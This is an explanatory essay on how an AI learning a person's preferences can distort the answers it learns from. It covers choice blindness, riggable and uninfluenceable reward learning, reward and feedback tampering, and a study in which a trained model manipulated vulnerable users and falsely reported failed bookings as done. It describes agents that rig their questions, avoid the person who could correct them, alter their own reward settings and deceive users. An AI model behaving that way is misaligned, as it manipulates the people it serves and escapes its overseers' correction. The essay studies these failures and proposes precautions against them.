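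Ghafouri and colleagues argue against blaming the inconsistencies on inattention, because they also occurred among people who passed attention checks, and they depended on the subject and the wording. An AI could average away random mistakes by asking more people, but in PluriHarms the less consistent half of the raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by 13 points out of 100. Part of this difference might arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests, but it isn't clear that the remaining raters were closer to the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better AI.

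Checking that answers are consistent also doesn't show whether the AI has understood them. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can give perfectly consistent answers and the AI will still misunderstand at least one of them.

### Defending an answer one never gave

An AI may check a hypothesis about a person's values by reading it back to them: "So you would put privacy before security. Why is that?" A Swedish experiment suggests that the person's agreement may be very weak evidence for the hypothesis, even if they give three good reasons for it.

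Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden from monitoring email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. By then, a strip of paper carrying the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing altered versions underneath. Two of the statements that participants read aloud now meant the opposite of what they had rated, with "forbidden" replaced by "permitted", for example, but the ratings were unchanged.

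People immediately noticed about a third of the reversals when the statements were general principles, and about half when the statements concerned issues then in the news. Overall, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three raters who did not know which statements had changed read transcripts of the explanations, and by their ratings 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally against their original opinion at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had given a strong rating, but even among ratings of 1 or 9, almost a third of the reversals went unnoticed.

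Psychologists call this choice blindness. Wu found it in the kind of work people do to train AI systems. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses, then explained their choice on a new page. In 200 cases, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

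These results matter for what an AI can learn when a person confirms its hypothesis. If people defend a position they never took, they are likely to give a fluent defence whether or not the hypothesis is correct, and the AI's answer model has to reflect that. Nobody swaps the answers in an ordinary labelling job, so the results don't show that the original choices were wrong. Wu's participants also had little reason to care which response won, and they could no longer see the two side by side.

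Such an exchange can also change what people want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people can come to like a rejected option more after someone passes it off as their choice. Wu cites experiments in which this change carried over to later choices between faces, and in which reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

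Simply asking people about an action can change how likely they are to take it, which psychologists call the mere-measurement effect. This matters to an AI that checks answers against behaviour. If it asks Miriam whether she intends to get a flu shot and then sees her at the clinic, it can't count the visit as independent confirmation of her answer, because she might not have gone if the question hadn't reminded her.

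### Whether there is a true preference to find

In the driving game, the researchers could tell how well the program had recovered the players' goal because they had taught the players what everything was worth. Miriam's father has no such list of points in his head. An AI can call one of his answers a mistake only if it assumes there is a fact he could be wrong about, and researchers disagree about whether there is one.

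One position is that people have true values and imperfect beliefs about them. The simplest support for it is the way people talk. Someone who gives up a legal career may say, "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer." That describes a false belief about a want, not a want that went away. On this view, feelings are evidence about values, and people can explain them away as they do other evidence. Someone who recoils from a vaccine needle needn't conclude that they are against the vaccine if they know they have always been afraid of needles. An AI that accepts this position has to model both how people's values lead to their beliefs about those values and how those beliefs lead to what they say.

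But people can learn about their true values only if those values exist. The former lawyer's present opinion may be no closer to the truth than his old one, and he may change his mind again in ten years without ever approaching a final answer. People who believe in true values can reply that only some of a person's opinions about their values correspond to something real in the mind, but nobody yet has a good account of what that correspondence would be.

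The opposing position is that a preference exists only as part of a way of modelling a person. A brain is a collection of cells, and saying that its owner wants something is a simplification that helps explain and predict what they do. Several simplifications may work about equally well but attribute different preferences to the same person. Once the AI has chosen a way of modelling people, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against, so the best it can do is model people as they would want to be modelled.

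The experiments don't show which of these positions is right, since both allow for answers that change with the wording. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that attitudes are unreal whenever people fail to notice a reversal, because that would mean half the Swedish population has no attitudes about the most prominent moral issues of the day. Ghafouri and colleagues believe that some preferences are genuine, but that in many domains "the preference does not exist before the question". This middle position seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. A preference that is stable, survives rewording and predicts behaviour is safe to use whichever position is right, so the disagreement matters only for preferences that fail at least one of these tests.

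Suppose Miriam's father says on Monday that he would choose his flat. On Thursday, after a doctor has told him what a broken hip is like, he chooses the care home. If he has a true preference, the AI should consider which answer he gave under better conditions, since the doctor may have informed him or merely frightened him. The AI can then discount the less reliable answer and expect further good questions to bring it closer to his true preference.

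If he has no preference apart from a model of him, neither of his answers gets a hidden fact wrong, and averaging them doesn't reveal one. The AI needs a rule for which occasions count, and choosing that rule is a value judgement. It could ask him whether he would rather decide such things on a calm day or straight after seeing the doctor, but his reply may also depend on how the AI words the question.

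The two positions differ most when the person objects to being corrected. An AI that believes he has a true preference can dismiss the objection as another mistake. That serves him well if the AI's model of his mistakes is accurate, but very badly otherwise. An AI that tries to model him as he wants to be modelled has to take the objection seriously, but it has weaker grounds for resisting a wish that somebody has talked him into. In both cases, the AI decides which of his answers to discount, which becomes dangerous if it has a stake in what he says.

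## How an AI with a stake in the answer distorts it

An AI that asks Miriam's father where he wants to live will also have to act on his answer. Moving him to a care home takes a few phone calls, while keeping him safe in his own flat could take years of visits, alarms and repairs. If the AI is rewarded for satisfying whatever objective it learns, it can earn that reward more easily if it learns that he puts health first than if it learns that he puts independence first. It therefore has a reason to ask him when he is more likely to choose health, such as just after a doctor has frightened him or while his daughter is in the room.

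The AI has a reason to distort people's answers only because it learns the objective and pursues it at the same time. Engineers often have a program learn a reward function from people first, and then have an agent maximise it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that does both at once. The advantage is that people can correct the reward function when the agent finds a loophole in it. But their answers also affect how much reward the agent can get, so it can gain by influencing what they say.

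*Rigging is a form of wireheading* compares this distortion to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing its task. In its example, a bot guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter, meaning those who know the password. The bot can earn more by giving the password away while asking for it. A leading question about someone's values works in much the same way.

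### The child who asks a parent

The main example in the 2020 paper is a child who wants career advice. The child is considering two reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor. Banking is easier, so the child can expect a reward of 10 after learning the banker reward function and 1 after learning the doctor one. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final.

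Whether this is a good way to learn depends on the child's prior, meaning what the child expects the parents to say:

| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
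| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and learns nothing. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, so the child asks the mother, who will say "banker". The same problem arises in a milder form whenever one parent is more likely than the other to say "banker". If the mother would say it 70 percent of the time and the father 40 percent, asking her is worth 7.3 on average and asking him 4.6.

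To define these terms, let h be a complete history of what the agent did and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that history. The average reward function after h is

e(h) = P(R₁ | h) · R₁ + P(R₂ | h) · R₂ + …

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The learning process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) · e(h), summed over all histories h, is the same for every policy π

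A learning process is unriggable if, from the start and at every later point in the agent's life, nothing the agent does changes which reward function it should expect to learn on average. The agent can still learn from such a process. If some policy does change that average, the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if facts that the agent can't change determine the right reward function, and the agent only finds out what those facts are. Let μ stand for a possible world, including what each parent would say if asked. There must then be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that

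P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all possible worlds μ

If the parents always agree, the child's process meets this condition. Banking is the right career in one possible world and medicine in the other, and both parents name the right one in each. Asking either parent therefore reveals which world the child is in.

If the parents answer independently, the process fails the condition. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, and one who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. No fact about that world could make both beliefs correct. The process is still unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is 50 percent whichever parent the child asks.

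### Why an unriggable process is not enough

An agent can exploit a learning process even when it can't change the average reward function it will learn. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour. If it gets white, it should learn the reward function that gives 1 when white wins, and if it gets black, the one that gives 1 when black wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours.

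With or without the swap, the agent has a 50 percent chance of learning each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its reward when its opponent wins, and losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore make the swap and throw the game. The definition of unriggable covers only how often the agent learns each reward function, while the definition of uninfluenceable also covers whether it learns the right one for the circumstances.

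### Three failures on a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a simulation. An agent starts on a grid with money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and each step subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent learns its reward function from the first parent it visits. Until then, it gives each reward function a probability of one half.

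They compared this standard agent with one whose learning process is uninfluenceable. The second agent treats as correct the reward function the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. They also used that reward function as the standard of correctness. Both agents learned their behaviour by trial and error.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reward function | Its correct score | Score of the uninfluenceable agent |
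| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same as each other, either equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

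In the first case, the standard agent asks the mother a question whose answer it already knows. Its learning process counts only answers it has heard, so it walks to her and back before taking the money. The uninfluenceable agent goes straight to the money and saves four steps.

In the second case, the agent refuses to ask. It knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until one of them does, it values the money at half of 10. The agent estimates that taking the money at once is worth 4.9. If it asked the father first, it would have to fetch the stethoscope instead, for a total of 0.7. Judged by the answer either parent would give, the agent gets nothing for the money and loses 0.1 for the step.

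In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. Half the time he gives the same answer as the mother, and the agent averages 5.2. The other half, the agent fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3, so its correct average is 2.45.

This last result depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's word counted instead, the agent would have been right to ask him. The first two results don't depend on that choice. The detour to the mother lowers the reward by 0.4 under both reward functions, and in the second case the parents agree. The refusal to ask is the most worrying result for an AI that learns from people, because a person who is never asked can't correct the AI.

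The experiment shows that an agent can find these strategies through ordinary training, without anyone designing it to be dishonest. The grid is tiny, though, so we can't infer from it how likely a capable AI is to behave like this.

### Losing under every candidate

An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that is worse than another under every candidate objective. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", as before, but asking the mother now loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father earns only 1. Yet asking the father is better whether the child should be a banker or a doctor.

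Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows one policy even though another would be sure to give it more reward under every reward function it might learn. They prove that an agent never does this if it maximises reward under an unriggable learning process. If the process is riggable, there is always some way to reassign the rewards, without changing how the agent learns, that makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

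The proof constructs such rewards. In a riggable process, there must be a point where two actions, a and b, lead the agent to expect different reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Choose the rewards as follows:

| | Reward after action a | Reward after action b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under R₁, which the agent learns if it takes a | 1 | 2 |
| Under R₂, which the agent learns if it takes b | −1 | 0 |

The agent gets 1 if it takes a and 0 if it takes b, so it takes a. But b would have been worth one point more under either reward function.

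A riggable process can be harmless if the agent's actual rewards give it no reason to rig the process. If banking and medicine paid the same, and both parents were equally easy to ask, the child would have no reason to prefer either parent. But an AI's designers can't be sure of this without knowing the rewards, and the AI is asking questions because nobody has managed to write those rewards down.

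Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a limited sense. Armstrong and colleagues show how to construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, as long as the set of possible worlds is large enough. The set of all deterministic worlds, in which each sequence of actions has one definite result, is always large enough.

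For the parents who answer independently, the construction gives these reward functions:

- If both would say "banker": 1½ times the banker reward function minus half the doctor one.
- If they would disagree: half of each.
- If both would say "doctor": 1½ times the doctor reward function minus half the banker one.

If the mother says "banker", the child considers the first two worlds equally likely. Their reward functions average to exactly the banker one, so the child behaves as before. But neither parent ever suggested an objective that counts medicine as bad. The equivalence also preserves undesirable behaviour, so the chess player would still lose on purpose. An unriggable process is as safe as an uninfluenceable one only if people might really hold the reward functions in the uninfluenceable version.

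### Learning what the person would have said

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual, which is a statement about what would have happened in other circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with three instructions to a new agent:

1. Maximise the reward function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
2. Maximise the reward function that will be in this envelope in an hour.
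3. Maximise the reward function that would have been in this envelope in an hour if nobody had switched you on.

The agent can't rig the first instruction, because it can't change the past. The second is highly riggable, because the agent can write its own message and put it in the envelope. The agent could do that under the third instruction too, but it would gain nothing, because its message doesn't affect what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

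The general method is to choose a default policy and let the AI learn what it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default, μ) · P(R | h), summed over all histories h

In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, but the uninfluenceable agent could skip the visit when it knew what she would say. When it didn't know, it had a reason to go and ask.

For Miriam's father, "if nobody had switched you on" would not work as a default, because without the AI, perhaps nobody would have asked him about the flat. The default has to include a question, so someone has to decide its wording, when to ask it and who should be in the room. The wording matters because the driving-game experiments found that different wordings can lead people to apply different standards. With a fixed default, the AI can't gain by choosing a wording that favours the care home, but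 if the default question is biased, the AI will learn the biased answer.

If the process is "asking a parent", the designers also have to define "asking" and "parent" in a way that the AI can apply to the world. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. A person knows roughly what it means to ask an old man what he wants, but a program might also count a polite nod, or his daughter's reply on his behalf, as his answer. Armstrong and colleagues leave this problem open.

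A more fundamental difficulty is that designers have to settle all this in advance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the AI may be able to influence their changes. Yet people may have good reason to modify it if they discover that the default question was misleading, or that the list of candidates left out what they care about most. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

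### Feedback tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same problem with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The paper uses the term "feedback tampering" for cases where an agent improperly influences the feedback that trains or updates its reward function. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's action to its reward. Such a path shows that the motive is possible, but not that the agent has it.

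In the career example, the child's choice of which parent to ask affects the answer, the answer affects the reward function, and the reward function affects the reward. In an uninfluenceable process, the answer doesn't affect the reward function, so the child can use the answer only as information.

Everitt and colleagues compare several agent designs in a grid with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also reach the reward function's settings and change them itself.

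| What the agent maximises | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Reward under whatever its reward function becomes | Changes the settings so that both objects count, then collects both |
| Reward under its current function, taking into account that later changes would alter its behaviour | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Reward under its current function, planning as if no change would ever come | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and collects diamonds once the user has corrected it |
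| Reward under the user's true objective, which it treats as an unknown fact | Goes to the user as soon as it can, then collects diamonds |
| Reward under the function the user would have set if the agent had gone to the user and stayed there | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them |

The last design is the counterfactual method, and the one before it is what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning. Direct learning is the closest to an AI that keeps a list of candidate objectives and updates their probabilities. Nothing the AI does can change a fact about what the user wants, which makes direct learning look safe. But designers have to supply the answer model, and the usual ones assume that a person is trying to choose well, which may not describe someone the AI has manipulated.

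The case of Miriam's father shows what can go wrong. The AI again starts with a 50 percent estimate that he puts health first. It expects him to choose the care home 80 percent of the time if he does, and 25 percent of the time if he puts independence first. Now suppose the AI could frighten him before asking, which would raise those figures to 95 and 90 percent.

| | Chance that he says "care home" | "Health first" after "care home" | "Health first" after "flat" | Average |
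| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral question | 52.5% | 76% | 21% | 50% |
| Frightening question, interpreted with a model that allows for fear | 92.5% | 51% | 33% | 50% |
| Frightening question, interpreted as if it were neutral | 92.5% | 76% | 21% | 72% |

If the AI's answer model allows for fear, the AI gains nothing by frightening the man it questions, because it learns almost nothing from a frightened answer. If it correctly predicts what he will say when frightened but interprets his answer as a calm one, it can expect to raise the probability of "health first" from 50 to 72 percent by frightening him. The process is riggable because the AI uses one model to predict his answers and another to learn from them. An AI that used one model for both would expect no advantage from frightening him, although it could still reach the wrong conclusion if that model were false.

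The counterfactual method only requires the AI to predict what people would say under the default, so it doesn't need such a model of manipulated answers. The AI can learn to make this prediction if the causes of people's answers work the same way in the real and the imagined case. But the AI may ignore real corrections. Suppose Miriam's father changes his mind after seeing a doctor, which he did only because the AI booked the appointment. Under a default in which the AI books no appointments, he would never have changed his mind, so the AI keeps following his earlier, less informed answer.

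Neither design prevents every kind of harm. Both give the AI a reason to gather more information without giving it a stake in any particular answer. People usually want the AI to gather information, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it might do so by forcibly interrogating the user.

To let people revise the process by which an AI learns its objective, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the AI use an uninfluenceable process but plan as if that process would never change. The AI then has no reason to encourage or resist a revision, and people can replace the process if it starts to cause problems. But the AI also has no reason to protect the process from accidental changes. The argument also holds only if the AI's objective affects the world solely through the AI's actions. This isn't the case if, for example, other people treat the AI differently because of what they know about its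 objective.

Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of their time mostly could not tamper seriously with their rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later cited evidence that leading models could carry out weak forms of tampering in scenarios that researchers had set up for the purpose.

### Work since 2024

One could avoid rigging by never letting the system that learns the objective also act on it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an argument for having a single policy do both, because useful behaviour such as asking the person questions can then emerge without anyone programming it. The argument concerns assistance games, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. An AI in such a game has no stake in a convenient answer, because it scores well only if it serves the person's real objective.

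Even so, the AI may mislead the person. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot whether a computer has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The AI can deceive her by making one of them look like a graphics machine, see which she picks, and use what it learns to serve her better when it schedules her later jobs.

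Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the person and the AI can tell each other what they know. This is a good argument for asking people directly instead of staging choices for them. But the proof assumes that communication takes no time or effort and that each side understands the other. Neither is true when an AI has many decisions to make and interviews a tired person about each one.

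Assistance games also assume that the person's objective stays the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop that assumption. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further one at +100. An AI that maximises his satisfaction at each moment makes a net gain from the third one onwards. It hasn't falsified his answers, because by then he does want conspiracy theories.

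Carroll and colleagues examine a remedy that closely resembles the counterfactual method. The AI judges each outcome by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing. This protects Bob, but it fails for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If the AI did nothing, Derek would never pursue this ambition and would never lose it. The AI therefore encourages him to become a poet, and he finds that he hates the life. The AI keeps encouraging him anyway, because he would still have wanted to be a poet if it had done nothing.

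"Doing nothing" can also be hard to define, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. If an AI has run a man's household for years, doing nothing from tomorrow would change his life, and perhaps his preferences, more than carrying on would. Some influence is also welcome. People use tutors and therapists partly to change, and an AI that always defers to the preferences they would have had without it can't help them develop better ones.

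Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose actions can change what people want. Each one either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful, even if the AI already knows every preference the person might develop and what would cause each one. The most cautious of the eight lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every one of those possible preferences, so in Bob's case the AI can only do nothing.

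## Precautions that protect the answers

An agent on a tiny grid can learn to rig its own learning process, and language models have learned comparable behaviour from users' feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as taking drugs. In another, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. At first, the model behaved well in nearly all conversations. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged users to give in to the temptation and told them that failed bookings had gone through.

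A model can learn such behaviour even if most users don't reward it. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of the users were gullible enough to approve of harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from their background and gave everyone else sensible advice. Training didn't change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

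Williams and colleagues tried to correct this by mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to three quarters of the training data. This hardly reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. It stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. An AI that learns people's objectives could do the same on a larger scale, by changing what they ask for when it can't easily provide it.

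The researchers simulated these users and designed some of them to reward harm, so the study shows what training can produce when such users exist, but not how many real people are like them. Experiments with people suggest that ordinary users reward milder forms of the same behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), talking to a sycophantic AI about a conflict made people less willing to repair it. They still trusted this AI more than one that wasn't sycophantic, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again.

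Sycophancy can also mislead an AI about what someone wants. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 11 models that, in 48 percent of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Suppose Miriam's father mentions the care home first only because she has just brought it up. A sycophantic model would tell him it sounds sensible, and he might become surer of it. *SWAY* (2026) cites findings that sycophantic models make people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. If the AI treats his confidence as a sign of a strong preference, it will mistake the effect of its own flattery for evidence of what he wants.

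An AI that learns from people's answers has to respond to them, so training it to resist its users is only a partial solution. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models shift towards a claim in the conversation whether or not the user presents it as their own belief. It warns that reducing sycophancy may make models less responsive to context in general.

An AI that set out to change people's answers would probably be good at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up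 to £1,000. The debaters shifted ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, an AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, while professional fundraisers persuaded them to give an extra 7 pence.

The researchers instructed these AIs to persuade, so the results don't show that an AI would persuade people while asking them questions. Opinions about policy may also be easier to change than opinions about one's own life. But the AI's advantage seems to have come from making so many claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. An AI that explains every option at length before asking about it may therefore strongly influence the answer.

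### Which of a person's values count

To protect someone's answers from influence, an AI's designers have to decide what they are protecting. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant could give authority to her judgement at different times, and each choice gives it a different reason to act:

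| Whose judgement counts | What the AI has reason to do |
| --- | --- |
| Alice's when she made the first request | Keep refusing, even if she has changed her mind for good reasons |
| Alice's at each moment | Soothe her worries about her health, so that she is content with fast food |
| Alice's at the end | Bring her round by any means that work, because her earlier objections don't count |
| Alice's as she would judge with better information or fewer biases | Follow that judgement, once somebody has decided which corrections to make |

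The first choice can lock people into values they would have outgrown, although it looks safest because nothing the AI does now can change what Alice said then. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he might otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later might not help, because the chatbot may have kept him in a state of mind where he gives the same answer.

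With the second choice, the AI may have a reason to make people easier to satisfy, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't switch back. An AI that plans far enough ahead will change the person's preferences if it could satisfy the new preferences better on average than it could ever satisfy the original ones.

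One possible precaution is to make AIs plan only a short way ahead, so that they can't benefit from slow changes in a person. This prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will show people clickbait, because they click on it now. One that looks further ahead can predict that clickbait will make people trust its recommendations less, so it has a reason to avoid it.

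The last choice is closest to what most people would want from a wise adviser, but someone has to decide which corrections are improvements. An AI can't learn this from Alice without first deciding which version of her to ask. The precautions below reduce the chance that the answer depends on what is convenient for the AI, but they don't resolve the question.

### Separating the questions from the reward

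The most direct precaution is to use one system to ask the questions and another to act on the answers. The interviewer is rewarded for accurately predicting what a person will say or choose, and gets no reward for a plan that is cheap or easy. This removes the incentive to interview Miriam's father when he is most likely to agree to the care home.

The separation has to cover everything that affects the answers. If the system that plans his care also makes his appointments, it can still send him to the doctor on the morning of the interview. The motive also returns if engineers later train both systems together on how satisfied he is with the outcome. Rewarding the interviewer for accurate predictions creates another motive, because it can improve its predictions by making people more predictable. Scoring it only on choices people make before they speak to it would avoid this, but it would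 then get no credit for learning about choices they haven't yet faced.

Separating the system that writes the questions from the one that acts also makes it harder to ask at the right moment. Trinh and colleagues found that many gaps become visible only once the work has started, so the acting system needs a way to report a gap without writing the question itself. The argument for separation comes mainly from the theory of riggable learning. None of the experiments described here compares a divided system with a combined one on real people's answers.

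A second precaution is to fix the questions before the AI has a stake in the answer. Someone decides on the wording, the time and who should be in the room before anybody knows what a care home would cost or how much work the flat would need. The AI then can't choose the version most likely to produce a convenient reply. This is a practical form of the counterfactual method.

Fixed questions can't cover what nobody thought of. If the local care home turns out not to allow dogs, Miriam's father should hear about it, but a rule against new questions would prevent that. A reasonable compromise is to allow new questions if someone without a stake approves them. The answers may also need to expire, or he could end up like Charlie, whose AI holds him to what he said years ago.

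### Asking about imagined behaviour

An AI can also learn what people want before it does anything that affects them, by showing them imagined behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method for this called ReQueST. It works in three steps:

1. The system learns a model of how its surroundings work, from random behaviour or recordings of safe behaviour.
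2. It uses that model to invent courses of events. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels.
3. When the person is satisfied with the predictions, an agent starts to act on them.

In the second step, the system invents four kinds of hypothetical events: one on which its networks disagree most, one it predicts the person will like best, one it predicts they will like least, and one as different as possible from those it has already shown. The second kind checks for mistakes in the plans the system rates highest. For Miriam's father, it might be a spotless room with a nurse always on call and a door that locks from the outside. He would see at once what the system had failed to learn. The third kind tests whether the system recognises harm, which it may not if its examples so far contain very little.

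Hypotheticals chosen only for their usefulness can become bizarre, so the system scores each one by

Score = usefulness + λ · log(probability of the hypothetical)

The probability comes from the model of the surroundings, and λ sets how much realism matters. If λ is 0, the system may produce scenes that people can't make sense of. If λ is very high, the system shows only ordinary events, which may not distinguish the candidate objectives. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a train that will hit several people unless the driver diverts it towards one. Someone who judges actions by their consequences and someone who follows strict rules agree about most journeys, so an AI would have to invent the rare case to tell them apart.

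*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a test in which an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. During training it started next to the goal, far from the trap, but in the final test it started near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and its agent never fell into the trap. Methods that asked only about places the agent had visited didn't identify any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST's agent didn't always reach the goal, and its success rate fluctuated between about 60 and 80 percent.

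The best level of realism depended on the task. The navigation task required unrealistic hypotheticals, since no journey from the training position was likely to reach the trap. Strictly realistic hypotheticals worked best in a car-racing game, where training and testing conditions were similar.

All the users were simulated and labelled everything correctly. Leike and Reddy also point out that a model of the surroundings can be hard to obtain in complicated settings, and life in a care home would be much harder to model than a racetrack. If the model leaves out loneliness, Miriam's father will be judging a care home unlike any real one.

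Asking people about imagined behaviour protects them more from the AI's mistakes than from its influence. An AI might learn a lot about a man's preferences by asking him about a vivid scene of a fall in the bathroom, but the scene might also frighten him into moving out of his flat. ReQueST offers some protection against this because it chooses scenes for what the system would learn from them, and the agent that benefits from the answers doesn't act until the person is satisfied. An AI that both chose the scenes and benefited from the answers would lack this protection.

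### Wording, order, askers and time

An AI with a stake in people's answers could use wording and order to influence them. Suppose Miriam's father would choose the care home 55 percent of the time if he hears about it first and 45 percent if he hears about it second. An AI that favors the care home will mention it first. If a coin toss decides the order, the chance that he chooses the care home is 50 percent whatever the AI prefers. The order may still affect his answer, but the AI knows the order and can allow for it.

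Balanced wording similarly offsets some people's tendency to agree. Half the questions ask whether he would give up some independence to be safer, and half ask whether he would accept more risk to stay independent. If he says yes to everything, the answers cancel out. This takes twice as many questions, and a balanced pair can still leave out what matters most to him. Both precautions work only on the features that somebody has thought to balance. For example, an AI that can't choose the order could still describe the care home's garden in appealing detail and the flat in a few words.

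Using independent askers avoids part of this problem, because the AI with a stake doesn't write the questions. Williams and colleagues note that when a company pays people to judge a model's replies, the model usually has no information about the person who will judge each one, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. A model that learns from its own users, however, can adapt to each person's weaknesses. An asker who has never met Miriam's father, and who passes on only his answers, would also keep some information about him from the system that plans his care.

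However, a stranger may ask worse questions. Someone who doesn't know that he had a bad experience in hospital won't ask about it. If several askers are all language models with similar training, they are also less independent than they seem and may flatter him in the same way. Williams and colleagues found that language models could recognise crude manipulation, such as praise for drug use, but often missed subtler attempts to steer people.

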